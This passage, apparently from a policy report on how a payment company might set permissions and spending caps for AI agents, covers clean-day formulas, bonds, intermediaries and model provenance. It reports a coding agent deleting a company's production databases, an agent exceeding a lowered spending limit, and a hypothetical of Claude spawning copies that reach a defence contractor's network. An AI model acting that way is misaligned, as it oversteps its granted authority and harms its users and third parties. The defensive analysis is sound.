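The bad-actor rule counts only convictions connected with securities, which keeps a director's drunk driving out of it. An agent scheme could similarly link each kind of offence to the permissions it bears on:

- **Payment fraud** matters most for paying.
- **Misuse of personal data** matters for logging in and reading private accounts.
- **Illegal marketing calls** matter for contacting people.
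- **Breaking into computers** matters for tools and for joining a network.
- **Copyright infringement** matters mainly to publishers deciding whether an agent may read their pages.

Deliberate deception is the exception, because a firm that lied to a regulator may also lie on its application.

A scheme then has to choose whether to count from the date of the conduct or the date of the order. The SEC counts from the order, so a fraud in 2018 that led to a regulator's order in 2026 could disqualify someone until 2036. Counting from the conduct would seem fairer to people who changed long ago, but it would reward firms for dragging out their cases. The order also has a clear date, while the parties may disagree about when the conduct ended.

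Software can change a lot in five years. If a deployer leaked data because of a fault in its agent, and an outside tester confirms the repair, there is little reason to keep limiting the agent for that fault. MATCH already makes this exception for card-security failures. Dishonesty by the firm's managers should count for longer, because repairing the software doesn't address it.

### New companies and new owners

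Suppose the dental firm's founders defrauded their customers, closed the company and opened another. A MATCH entry can list up to five owners, who can be searched for by name, phone number or email address. Debarment officials can treat a new company with the same managers, owners or main employees as an affiliate of the old one, but must notify it and let it respond before excluding it. The bad-actor rule would cover all three founders, because each owns at least 20% of the company.

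Searching for people also produces false matches. MATCH returns similar names by design, such as "Lee" and "Leigh", and the acquirer must work out whether it has found the same person. Even a correctly identified person may have done nothing wrong. The debarment rules attribute a firm's misconduct to an individual only if that person took part in it, knew about it or had reason to know. An agent scheme should probably copy that test. Otherwise, the founders' misconduct could still count against an engineer who knew nothing about it when that engineer moves to another firm.

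Under the bad-actor rule, an affiliate's offences generally don't count if they happened before it became affiliated with the company selling the securities, according to Morrison & Foerster's *FAQs Disqualification Provisions*. They do count if the affiliate controls that company, or if whoever controlled the affiliate at the time of the offences now controls both. So if the laboratory bought a deployer with a bad record, that record wouldn't stop the laboratory from using the exemption.

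For agents, it makes sense to leave the record with the acquired deployer and not extend it to the laboratory's other products. The agent's code and staff may be unchanged the day after the sale. The laboratory could clear the record by showing what it had changed, much as a genuine change of ownership can shorten a debarment.

### A privacy settlement from four years ago

Imagine a deployer whose agent manages household bills. In December 2022 the deployer settled a complaint that it had passed customers' purchase histories to advertisers, but did not admit doing so. It now asks the payment company for permission to read users' transaction histories and make payments for them.

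None of the three systems would likely exclude it. The complaint involved no terminated card account, so it wouldn't have led to a MATCH listing. Privacy violations aren't among the specific grounds for debarment, and a three-year debarment would have ended by now anyway. The bad-actor rule covers orders from securities, banking and insurance regulators, among others, but not an ordinary privacy settlement.

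The settlement is also weak evidence that the deployer did what the complaint alleged. A small firm may pay $50,000 to avoid spending $200,000 on a trial it expects to win. The complaint still matters, because the deployer is asking for the same kind of data it allegedly misused. The payment company can use the settlement to decide what to ask the deployer, without treating it as proof.

The complaint hardly matters for payments, because selling data to advertisers is a different kind of misconduct from overcharging customers. The deployer should get the same payment terms as a similar firm with no legal history. When deciding on access to transaction histories, the payment company should ask what the deployer promised in the settlement, whether anyone has checked that it kept those promises, who receives the data now, and whether customers have made similar complaints since. If the settlement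 terms are confidential, the deployer can still have an outside auditor trace where its data goes.

A deployer that could show a clean audit and no further complaints would have a good case for both permissions. If it offered only a new privacy policy, the payment company could let the deployer's agent pay bills but deny it access to the histories. With a five-year limit, the settlement would drop out of the file in December 2027, unless a new complaint suggested a pattern.

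## Setting permissions and limits from what is known

The payment company now has a file on each applicant, but a file doesn't say how many dollars a day an agent may spend. It could get there in four steps:

1. Set basic limits for every agent, whoever made it.
2. Raise an agent's limits as evidence about it accumulates.
3. Ask the user again before any act that nobody can reverse.
4. Record the reason for each permission and the events that would end it.

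Starting with low spending limits keeps early mistakes cheap, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues. The basic limits would cap spending per purchase, per day and per month. The company should also check what each payment is for, because an agent can stay within its budget and still waste the money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about keeping to a budget, but only 7 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers.

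Across all 12 models, 112 of the 141 successful scams were either a second charge for something the agent had already bought or a charge above the listed price. A payment company could catch most of these by comparing each charge with earlier receipts and the listed price. The test used tiny sums, each model tried each task once, and the researchers' company runs the gateway that connected the models.

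For the third step, the company has to decide which acts are irreversible. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. Drafting an email is fully reversible, blocking a card is partly reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. The company should ask users for confirmation sparingly, because people who approve dozens of requests a day tend to stop reading them. If the company sees from its logs that users are approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They propose testing users with an occasional wrong request, which the system blocks even if the user approves it.

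The authorisation also has to be current. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buying agent whose owner cuts its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The payment company should therefore look up the limit at the moment of payment, and could hold large payments for a cooling-off period.

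The record for each permission can be short. For the dental firm, it might read: "$500 a day at three named suppliers. Founders identified, 30 clean days. Ends if the model or the owners change." Hsu and colleagues would also note whether each fact was measured, found in the agent's settings, read in a document or taken on the owner's word. After a loss, the company could see which fact was wrong.

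### From clean days to a daily cap

Suppose the payment company accepts an expected loss of $50 per agent per day. A bad day is one on which the agent loses everything it is allowed to spend. After 300 days without a bad day, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%, on the daily chance of one. The daily spending cap is then $50 / 0.01, or $5,000. If the company can recover 80% of its losses through refunds, a bad day costs it only a fifth of the cap, so the cap can rise to $25,000.

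After 30 clean days, the bound is 10% and the cap is $500. The firm can raise the cap by posting a bond, a deposit it forfeits if its agent causes a loss. With a $5,000 bond, the company loses only the part of any loss above $5,000, so the cap becomes $5,500.

The cap is (*L*/*p* + *B*) / (1 − *r*), where *L* is the accepted daily loss, *p* is the bound on the chance of a bad day, *r* is the share of losses the company recovers, and *B* is the bond.

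| Clean days | Bound on a bad day | Basic cap | If 80% is recoverable | With a $5,000 bond instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $50 | $250 | $5,050 |
| 30 | 10% | $500 | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,667 | $8,333 | $6,667 |
| 300 | 1% | $5,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |

A new agent might go wrong on any day, so it gets only $50, which still covers the $35 book. The bond matters most at the start, when the firm has no other evidence to offer.

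The calculation tends to overstate the expected loss, because few failures would use up the whole cap and 1% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the most likely rate. If every failure rate had seemed equally plausible at the start, the best estimate after 300 days without a failure would be 1 in 302, and the expected loss at a $5,000 cap would be about $17 a day.

It also assumes that the chance of a bad day is constant and that each day is independent of the others, which stops being true when the agent changes. And it assumes that the company notices failures immediately. Disputes can arrive weeks after a payment, so a day should count as clean only once most of its disputes would have come in. A monthly cap limits the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed. Without one, the company could lose $55,000 over ten days at the $5,500 daily cap and have only one $5,000 bond to set against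 it.

### When someone is trying to beat the formula

The biggest problem is that the formula treats failures as accidents. A fraudster can buy ordinary things for 300 days, earn a $5,000 cap and then steal $5,000. Reid and colleagues call this kind of behaviour "last-mile betrayal". The record of clean days is accurate, but it doesn't show what the owner was planning.

So the cap also has to stay below what it costs the owner to lose the identity. Suppose a fraudster can set up a new company and find somebody willing to lend a passport for $1,000. With a $5,000 cap and no bond, stealing the full amount makes a profit of $4,000. With a $5,000 bond and a $5,500 cap, the fraudster forfeits the bond, has to pay for a new identity and ends up $500 worse off. But if the company followed the table and raised the bonded cap to $10,000 after 300 days, stealing would be profitable again. For this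 applicant, the cap should stay below $6,000 no matter how long the clean record is.

Waiting adds little to the fraudster's costs, since one person can keep many identities waiting at once. An established firm would also lose future business if it committed fraud, but the payment company can't assume that a firm it hardly knows planned to stay in business.

The 80% recovery rate also can't be relied on in cases of fraud, because a thief will choose gift cards or other nonrefundable goods. The $25,000 cap should therefore apply only to refundable purchases, with a much lower limit on everything else.

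### Adding up limits

If a new agent can spend $500 a day after 30 days of good behavior, a hundred new identities can expose the company to a loss of $50,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The company therefore has to set a single cap for each beneficial owner, shared by all the agents and companies that person controls. A fraudster could still recruit a hundred people to pose as owners, but that costs far more than registering a hundred web domains.

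The same problem arises when one agent starts others. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, deducts every sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget, so the group can't spend more than the first agent could alone. A total limit is harder to enforce across services. According to sysdesign-wiki, Stripe's default limit for agents that sign up for paid online services is $100 a month at each provider, with no limit on the total across providers. An agent with accounts at 20 providers could therefore spend $2,000 a month.

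A cap per owner doesn't limit the total loss from a fault that unrelated owners share. Suppose 1,000 deployers use the same developer's software and each has a $5,000 cap. If each failed independently on 1% of days, about ten would fail on a typical day, costing $50,000. One faulty update could make all 1,000 fail on the same day and cost $5 million. Hsu and colleagues describe the same danger on platforms, where a compromised tool or an overly broad login template appears in every agent at once.

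The payment company therefore also needs a cap for each developer, based on how much it could afford to lose in one day. The agent builder and the model developer need separate caps, since either could cause the fault. Nobody can push an update to open-weight models that deployers have already downloaded, but a newly discovered attack might work on all of them.

### Sharif's trust levels

The most detailed published scale of spending limits is in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026). The document is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard. The figures here are from the March version; Sharif issued a second version in August.

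Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100, based equally on five things: whether someone has verified its code, how many of its payments succeeded, how consistently it behaves, how long it has operated and how few anomalies it has had. The score determines the agent's level. For most levels, the agent must also stay a minimum time before moving up.

| Level | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Earliest day | Cap from the $50 rule by then |
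|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $0 | $0 | 0 | $50 |
| L1 | $10 | $50 | 0 | $50 |
| L2 | $100 | $500 | 7 | $117 |
| L3 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 21 | $350 |
| L4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 51 | $850 |

The two approaches agree on the first $50 and then differ widely. After 51 clean days, the chance of a bad day could still be 5.9%. With a limit of $200,000, the expected loss could then be almost $11,800 a day.

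Sharif acknowledges that a patient attacker could reach the top level in about 60 days, but suggests that running a legitimate operation for that long may cost more than the fraud would bring in. That seems unlikely when $200,000 is available in a single day. Each successful payment adds half a point, up to 30 points, so 60 purchases of any size earn the full bonus. Payments between agents in the same developer account earn nothing, but a fraudster could get around this rule with two accounts.

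The draft does require a daily cap on all of a developer's agents together, which limits the damage from creating a hundred of them. But it gives no amount for that cap, doesn't combine accounts that belong to the same beneficial owner, and reports no tests. The payment company could usefully adopt the waiting periods and the developer-wide cap, but should calculate its own dollar limits.

### What AgentValve's tests showed

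AgentValve, which has been tested, limits how much a fraudulent group can take based on how much trust honest agents have extended to it. Each payment temporarily uses up trust along a path from buyer to seller. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust is restored and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, the trust along the path is permanently lost.

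Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two simple policies that let a group's limit grow with the number or value of its good reviews. With 10,000 fake identities, both policies exposed buyers to 10,000 times the loss that AgentValve allowed. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

To provide that protection, AgentValve had to refuse many payments. On a network of 1,055 participants based on real Ethereum transactions, it approved only half of the sampled payments even at its loosest settings. On a denser simulated network of 8,192 participants, it approved nearly all sampled payments. It may therefore work well in a mature market but badly in a new one.

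The limit also doesn't cap total losses over time. Satisfied buyers extend more trust, so a patient seller can raise the limit before cheating. If the victims don't complain before a deadline, the trust they used becomes available again and the seller can cheat them a second time.

AgentValve protects buyers from sellers, whereas the payment company is mainly worried about the agents that buy. The company could still apply the same principle by taking a newcomer's limit out of the cap of an established client that vouched for it, which would give the client a reason to vouch carefully.

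### Bonds and insurance

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares agents with building contractors, who post performance bonds. It proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until someone has evaluated the work, and requiring the provider to post collateral before the agent handles a user's money. Cash is simpler for a payment company, but *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could also deposit computing credits and forfeit them for breaking a contract.

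A bond is worth its full amount only if nobody else can claim it. If the dental firm pledged the same $5,000 to ten services and one fault harmed them all, each might get $500. The payment company should hold the money itself or get a bank to guarantee it.

Insurance covers losses from accidents but does much less about fraud. A fraudster loses nothing when an insurer pays, and policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. In the formula, insurance can therefore raise the share of losses the company recovers, but not the cost of losing an identity.

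An insurer's decision may also be useful evidence, because an insurer that has to pay claims has a better reason to test an agent properly than a certifier that only collects fees. According to Fortune (2025), the startup AIUC combines a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the system is. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that providers register specific promises about what their agents won't do.

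Insurance cover is patchy for now. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that insurers mostly haven't priced the risk from agents into their existing policies, and that exclusions are growing. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes in which the customer blames the developer and the developer says the customer set the agent up wrongly.

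Before counting an insurance policy towards a cap, the payment company should check that the policy explicitly covers AI agents, that the company can claim on it directly, and that its payout limit is high enough for all the clients that share it. A fault that hit thousands of agents at once could exhaust that limit just when the company needed to claim.

### When to check again

A cap is based on evidence about a particular agent with particular owners. When either changes, some of that evidence no longer applies.

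| Event | Immediate response | What restores the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model change | Reduce the cap to $500 | Tests of the new version, then clean days |
| Sale of the company | Treat the new owners as newcomers | Identity checks, and a new bond if they want a higher cap |
| Incident | Suspend the permission involved | A known cause, a tested repair and a recalculated cap |
| Stolen key | Freeze the agent and any agents it started | A new key, once the owner has proved its identity by another route |

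Even a switch between two models from the same maker needs a check. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Hawkins (2026) points out in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that the agent's key won't reveal the change. But cutting the cap all the way to $50 would be a mistake, because firms might then put off installing security fixes.

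*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains access to a new tool. Its example is an agent that was approved to read a calendar and later gains access to payments.

A fraudster could buy an agent with 300 clean days on its record instead of waiting to build that record. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) would give an agent a new identity whenever a different organisation takes authority over it, so that approvals don't carry over unnoticed. Any bad record should still follow the agent after a sale, but the new owners shouldn't get a higher cap because of its clean days.

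The company should reduce the cap to zero after deliberate fraud, but it can recalculate the cap after an honest mistake. For example, one bad day in 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%, which reduces the basic cap from $5,000 to about $3,200.

When a key is stolen, revoking it quickly matters most, because the thief can spend up to the cap every day until somebody notices. Sharif's draft requires revocation to take effect within one second. Under *InterSAGE* (2026), revoking an agent also revokes every agent to which it has delegated authority. The company should keep the old public key, as *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends, so it can still verify earlier records. Once the real owner has a new key, its clean days can count again.

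Setting permissions this way relies partly on firms reporting changes, and some won't. Hsu and colleagues mention that an approval could lapse after a fixed number of days unless the firm renews its evidence. With a 90-day limit, an unreported change would go unnoticed for at most 90 days, provided the company tests the agent again at each renewal.

### A tier for each applicant

The payment company could combine these rules into four tiers. The dollar amounts apply to spending the user hasn't individually approved. Purchases the user approves one by one, like the $35 book, can go up to the user's own card limit.

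| Tier | What the company needs | Unapproved spending per day | Other permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A verified user | $50 | Reading public pages, using tools whose effects are easy to undo |
| 2 | A verified person or firm responsible for the agent, and 30 clean days | $500 | Reading a user's account |
| 3 | A verified firm, tests of the current version and a $5,000 bond | $5,050, rising to $5,500 after 30 clean days | Changing a user's account, writing to known contacts |
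| 4 | A contract with a firm that could pay for a large loss | Negotiated | Joining a network |

The last column can't come from the formula, because no refund makes up for leaked data. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete the production databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. A spending cap would not have prevented the deletion. Even at tier 4, an agent should get only the permissions its task requires.

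**The laboratory** belongs in tier 4. With one incident per million payments and one payment a day, the formula would cap each user's assistant at $50 million, which is too high to be a useful limit. Users could instead choose their own limits, up to perhaps $5,000 a day. The contract should make the laboratory liable for faults in its software, cap the total for all its agents, and require it to release new versions to a small share of users first.

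The dental firm can enter tier 3 if it posts the bond and its agent passes the tests. All 60 practices run the same software, so they have to share one cap. Without the bond, the cap would be $500 a day even after 30 clean days. That is about $8 per practice, which might not cover a box of gloves. With the bond, the cap would be $5,500 a day, or about $92 per practice. The agent could order only from the suppliers' fixed catalogues, and a practice would have to approve any larger order itself.

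**The home user** starts in tier 1 and can move to tier 2 after 30 clean days, because a named person with a bank account is responsible for the agent. Most household shopping would fit within these limits, and the user can approve a larger purchase by phone.

The platform shouldn't get a single tier for all its clients. If the platform names the client behind each request, the payment company can assess the national airline for tier 4 and turn away the person who signed up with a stolen card. Several thousand businesses would share one newcomer's cap of $50 a day for requests that don't name the client, so in practice their agents could make only purchases that a verified user approves.

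## Intermediaries that hide where an agent comes from

The tiers work only if the payment company knows whose agent is asking. A firm that it has refused, or limited to $50 a day, has a reason to send its requests through someone with a better reputation.

Most intermediaries are honest. Small firms rent computers, buy models and use platforms because doing everything themselves would cost too much. But each of these arrangements can also be used to hide where an agent comes from, and from outside the two uses look much the same.

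| Route | Ordinary use | Use for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled model | A firm trains a published model further and sells it under its own brand | The firm denies using anybody else's model |
| Resold model access | A cloud company sells a laboratory's model under a public agreement | A seller shares its accounts with people the laboratory won't serve |
| Router | One connection gives customers a choice of many models | The router uses a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered |
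| Platform that signs for clients | A small business avoids managing its own keys | A refused firm's requests arrive under the platform's name |
| Shell company | A founder keeps a new venture's debts separate | A banned owner applies through a company with no history |
| Borrowed ID | An employee uses the employer's agent | Somebody rents out a verified account |
| Sub-agent | An agent passes part of a job to a cheaper one | An approved agent passes the job to one the service would refuse |

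The arrangement is therefore poor evidence of dishonesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses better signs to separate documented sellers of model access from concealed ones: whether the seller publishes where its access comes from, whether customers use their own accounts with the developer, whether a registered company is responsible for the service, and whether the seller respects the developer's regional limits.

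A false answer to a direct question would be clearer evidence still, but the payment company has to ask the question first.

### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer discovered this within hours by recording the traffic from Cursor's software, which contained the model's ID.

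Both companies then confirmed that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

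Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor compared possible base models on things like coding knowledge and chose Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion parameters. Cursor trained the model further on data that was mostly code, then had it practise large numbers of coding tasks and rewarded good solutions. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the launch post for the next version.

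This looks like an ordinary supply chain with a misleading announcement. Moonshot knew about the arrangement and was pleased with it. Still, if the payment company's form had a field only for the "model developer", Cursor could have entered its own name with some justification, because it did most of the training. If the payment company was tracking models from the six companies in the September advisory, which include Moonshot, it would then have missed this one. The form should therefore also have a field for the model the developer started from.

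The answer would help the company find known weaknesses, but the company couldn't assume that Kimi's test results, good or bad, also apply to Composer 2. Cheating seems to depend heavily on training, and Cursor did a great deal of additional training.

### Resold access to models

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", sellers that use their own accounts to offer well-known models in places where the developers don't sell them. The sellers don't document how they provide this access. By following code published with research papers, the researchers found 17 such sellers and 187 papers that had used them. Fifteen of the 17 didn't make clear who they were, and four had shut down by the time the study came out.

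They then tested eight models from each of three popular sellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers didn't match the advertised model. At two sellers, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from Z.ai. Such a match suggests a swap but doesn't prove one. The other 14 sellers may be better or worse than these three.

Such a seller can hide both who is using a model and which model it is. The laboratory sees only the seller's account, so it may be serving a customer it has already refused. The customer can't tell whether the model that answers is the one named on the price list. A small deployer could therefore tell the payment company in good faith that its agent runs on GPT-5 when it doesn't.

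Criminals also buy from resellers. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using hacking software written for security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

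The two kinds of supply need different remedies because a laboratory can look for and close a reseller's accounts, but nobody can withdraw a model that an attacker has already downloaded. The agency also found that the attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of them. If a service has left a forgotten password exposed, fixing that is more urgent than identifying the model that found it.

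### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without copying the model itself. In distillation, the developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. The new model contains none of the stronger model's parameters, so nothing in its file shows where those abilities came from.

Resold access and distillation can occur together. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic's claim is right, companies it had refused to serve gained access under other names and then released models without Claude's name on them.

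Distillation can be done openly. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the answers of its own model, R1, and it named both R1 and the base model in each title. Without those titles, a service would have had trouble telling whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta had developed a given model, and any of the three answers would be defensible.

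A distilled model should not get credit for the stronger model's safety record, because its developer chooses which answers to copy and may leave out the refusals. The new model can also pick up faults without anyone noticing. *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model trained on lists of numbers written by another model could pick up that model's fondness for owls, though the lists never mentioned owls. This happened only when both models had started from the same base, so it probably doesn't apply to most distillation between rival companies. Either way, the payment company would learn more by testing the new model than by tracing where its abilities came from.

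### Correspondent banking

Banks have long dealt with hidden customers. A small foreign bank that wants to send dollars usually opens an account with a large bank, called its correspondent, in a place like New York. The small bank's customers then pay through that account. One of them may be another bank with customers of its own, an arrangement called nesting. As a result, the correspondent moves money for people it has never heard of.

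The FATF recommendations require the correspondent to learn what business the small bank does, how well regulators supervise it, and how good its own checks are. A senior manager must approve the relationship. The correspondent may not deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere. If the small bank's customers can use the account directly, the correspondent must make sure that the small bank has checked them and can hand over the information when asked.

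But FATF made clear in its 2016 guidance that the correspondent does not have to check every customer's customer. A correspondent with hundreds of client banks would otherwise have to investigate millions of customers. Instead, it is supposed to monitor the payments and ask the small bank about any that look odd. US rules go slightly further for foreign banks in riskier categories, requiring the correspondent to find out which other foreign banks are nested behind them.

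The arrangement depends on the small bank telling the truth. In December 2022, Danske Bank pleaded guilty to defrauding US banks. Its Estonian branch had moved about $160 billion through them for customers from outside Estonia, and Danske had misled them about those customers and its own controls. It agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. The penalty rightly fell on the bank that had vouched falsely, but it came years after most of the money had moved.

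### Front merchants

In the equivalent trick in card payments, a shop that no acquirer would accept puts its sales through the account of a shop that an acquirer has accepted. For example, Hamid Akhavan and Ruben Weigand used fake online shops, which claimed to sell things like dog products and face creams, to get more than $150 million of marijuana purchases past banks that didn't allow them. In March 2021, a New York jury convicted both men of conspiracy to commit bank fraud.

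Card networks forbid a merchant to submit another business's sales, and they hold the acquirer responsible for what its merchants submit. They do allow a payment facilitator, such as Square, to take cards on behalf of thousands of small shops, but it has to identify the shop in each payment. This is why a café's name appears after the letters "SQ" on a card statement.

Test purchases work well against front merchants, because a seller can lie about everything except which account receives the money. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods that spammers had advertised and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues found that when brand owners made such purchases and complained to the card networks, the sellers lost their accounts and often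 struggled to replace them.

A payment company could do the same with agents by hiring one of the platform's clients, as an ordinary customer would, and checking whose name is on the request.

### Caller authentication

The telephone system comes closest to what agents need, because phone companies already sign for their customers' traffic. In the United States, the company where a call starts attaches a signature with one of three levels, under a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN.

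| Level | What the phone company states |
|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number on display |
| B, partial | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use that number |
| C, gateway | It passed the call on, for example from abroad, and can't vouch for the caller |

The largest US phone companies have had to sign calls since June 2021, but each company chooses the attestation level itself, which is a weakness. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice and displayed a local Democrat's phone number. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A, the highest level. It later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, and promised to check its customers properly.

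Many unwanted calls carry an A, the top level. TransNexus, a telecoms software company, publishes monthly counts in which a large share of signed robocalls have one. Some of these labels are correct. A robocaller that gives its real name and rents its own numbers has earned its A, because the level concerns the number and not the purpose of the call. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, put US robocalls at roughly 50 billion in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024. These figures don't show that the scheme has succeeded, though they are only a rough test of it, because they include appointment reminders and other lawful calls, and older network equipment strips the signatures from many calls.

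The FCC's register is a stronger tool. Every phone company must be listed on it and describe how it prevents illegal calls, and phone companies must refuse traffic from any company that isn't listed. In December 2024 the FCC told 2,411 companies to fix faulty entries or explain themselves, and in August 2025 it removed more than 1,200. Removal cuts a company off from the whole US network at once. But most of these companies were removed for paperwork failures, which are easier to prove than carrying fraudulent calls. Their owners could also register again under a new company.

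One recent change seems especially useful for agents. Since September 2025, a phone company that pays another company to sign its calls has had to choose the level itself and use its own certificate. Its calls therefore no longer benefit from the signing company's reputation.

### What to ask of an intermediary

The payment company could borrow from each of these systems. It could require an intermediary that brings in other firms' agents to make a statement about each client and keep it up to date. A single letter rating, like the one attached to a phone call, would combine facts that the payment company needs separately.

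| What the intermediary states | If it can't |
|---|---|
| The client's legal name and owners, and how it checked them | The client shares one newcomer's cap with all the others like it |
| Which model the agent uses, and which model that one started from | The agent gets no credit for any model's test results |
| Whether the client has clients of its own | The payment company treats the client as another intermediary |
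| Whether the agent can start or hire other agents | The agent has to do the work itself |

The same duties would have to pass down the chain. If one of the platform's clients were a smaller platform, that client would make the same statements about its own clients. The payment company wouldn't check all of those clients itself, just as a New York bank doesn't, but it could demand the name behind any particular payment.

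Current technical standards won't automatically show where an agent comes from. Chan and colleagues mention chains of deployers in their 2024 paper but leave them for future work. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not which person or company is legally responsible for it. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, describes how the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has let any program register itself and receive credentials, which produces large numbers of anonymous clients. Valid credentials may therefore be evidence only that a program has registered.

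South also warns that agents can hand work to sub-agents with no clear way to narrow the authority passed on at each step. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a hypothetical result in *How to Count AIs*. The Claude app offers to speed up a user's home internet, and the user taps "Yes". Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents from several other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

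One proposal is a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people and run by AIs, whose every action would carry a digital certificate. Its proponents don't expect enough people to adopt it voluntarily, and want the law to require it. Without waiting for such a law, a payment company can refuse any request that doesn't lead back to a responsible person or firm, and hold the deployer of the first agent liable for everything the others do with its permission.

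### Making the voucher pay

An intermediary earns money from every client it brings in, so it has a reason to believe what clients tell it. Liability for clients' fraud can make checking worthwhile, but only if the intermediary covers enough of the losses. Suppose checking a client costs $20 and cuts the chance that the client commits fraud in a given year from 1% to 0.2%. If the average fraud costs $5,000, the check prevents $40 of expected losses. An intermediary that covers all the losses saves money by checking. One that covers only a quarter would save $10 by spending $20, so it will skip the check.

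In general, the intermediary has to bear at least *c* / (*d* × *h*) of any loss, where *c* is the cost of the check, *d* is the reduction in the chance of fraud, and *h* is the average loss. Here that minimum is a half. The payment company would need estimates of all three figures, and *d* is probably the hardest to estimate, so setting the share well above the minimum would be safer.

Liability is worth little if the intermediary has no money. Some of it should therefore take the form of a deposit.

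Checking a random sample of an intermediary's statements about its clients can reveal false ones before any loss appears. For each client in the sample, the intermediary would have to produce the documents behind its statement within a few days. If 2% of the statements are false, a sample of 150 will include at least one false statement 95% of the time, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05. If only one statement in a thousand is false, the same sample will include one just 14% of the time, so sampling is good for exposing a careless intermediary but bad for finding a single swindler.

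### The platform's several thousand clients

Suppose the platform has 4,000 clients. Every request should carry a client number and the platform's statement about that client. The payment company also needs the legal names, at least of clients who want more than the basic limits, because it has to screen for sanctions and add up the limits of clients with the same owner. The platform may worry that the payment company will use the client list to try to take its business, but a contract can restrict what the company does with the list.

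The national airline should sign with its own key, as phone companies now must, even if the platform runs the software. The airline would then keep its permissions if the platform lost its own. The platform hasn't checked the name given by the person who signed up that morning with a stolen card, so that client stays under the shared $50 cap. If the client steals something, the platform pays.

With the figures above, a platform could expect 40 frauds a year, or $200,000 in losses, if it checked nobody, and eight, or $40,000, if it checked everybody. A $200,000 deposit would therefore roughly cover the losses from a year in which the platform quietly stopped checking. The payment company could accept a smaller deposit from a platform that had passed several rounds of sampling.

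If a sample turned up false statements, the company could move only the clients that had joined since the last clean sample down to the shared limit until the platform had checked them again. Expelling all 4,000 clients would punish the airline for somebody else's stolen card, and the threat would be less credible because the company's staff would hesitate to carry it out.

### Identifying a model from its answers

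None of this shows whether the platform or its client has named the right model, but the payment company can do some testing of its own. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's natural characteristics, from watermarks, which someone adds deliberately. A tester needs the model's weights to examine its internals, and otherwise has only its answers to work with.

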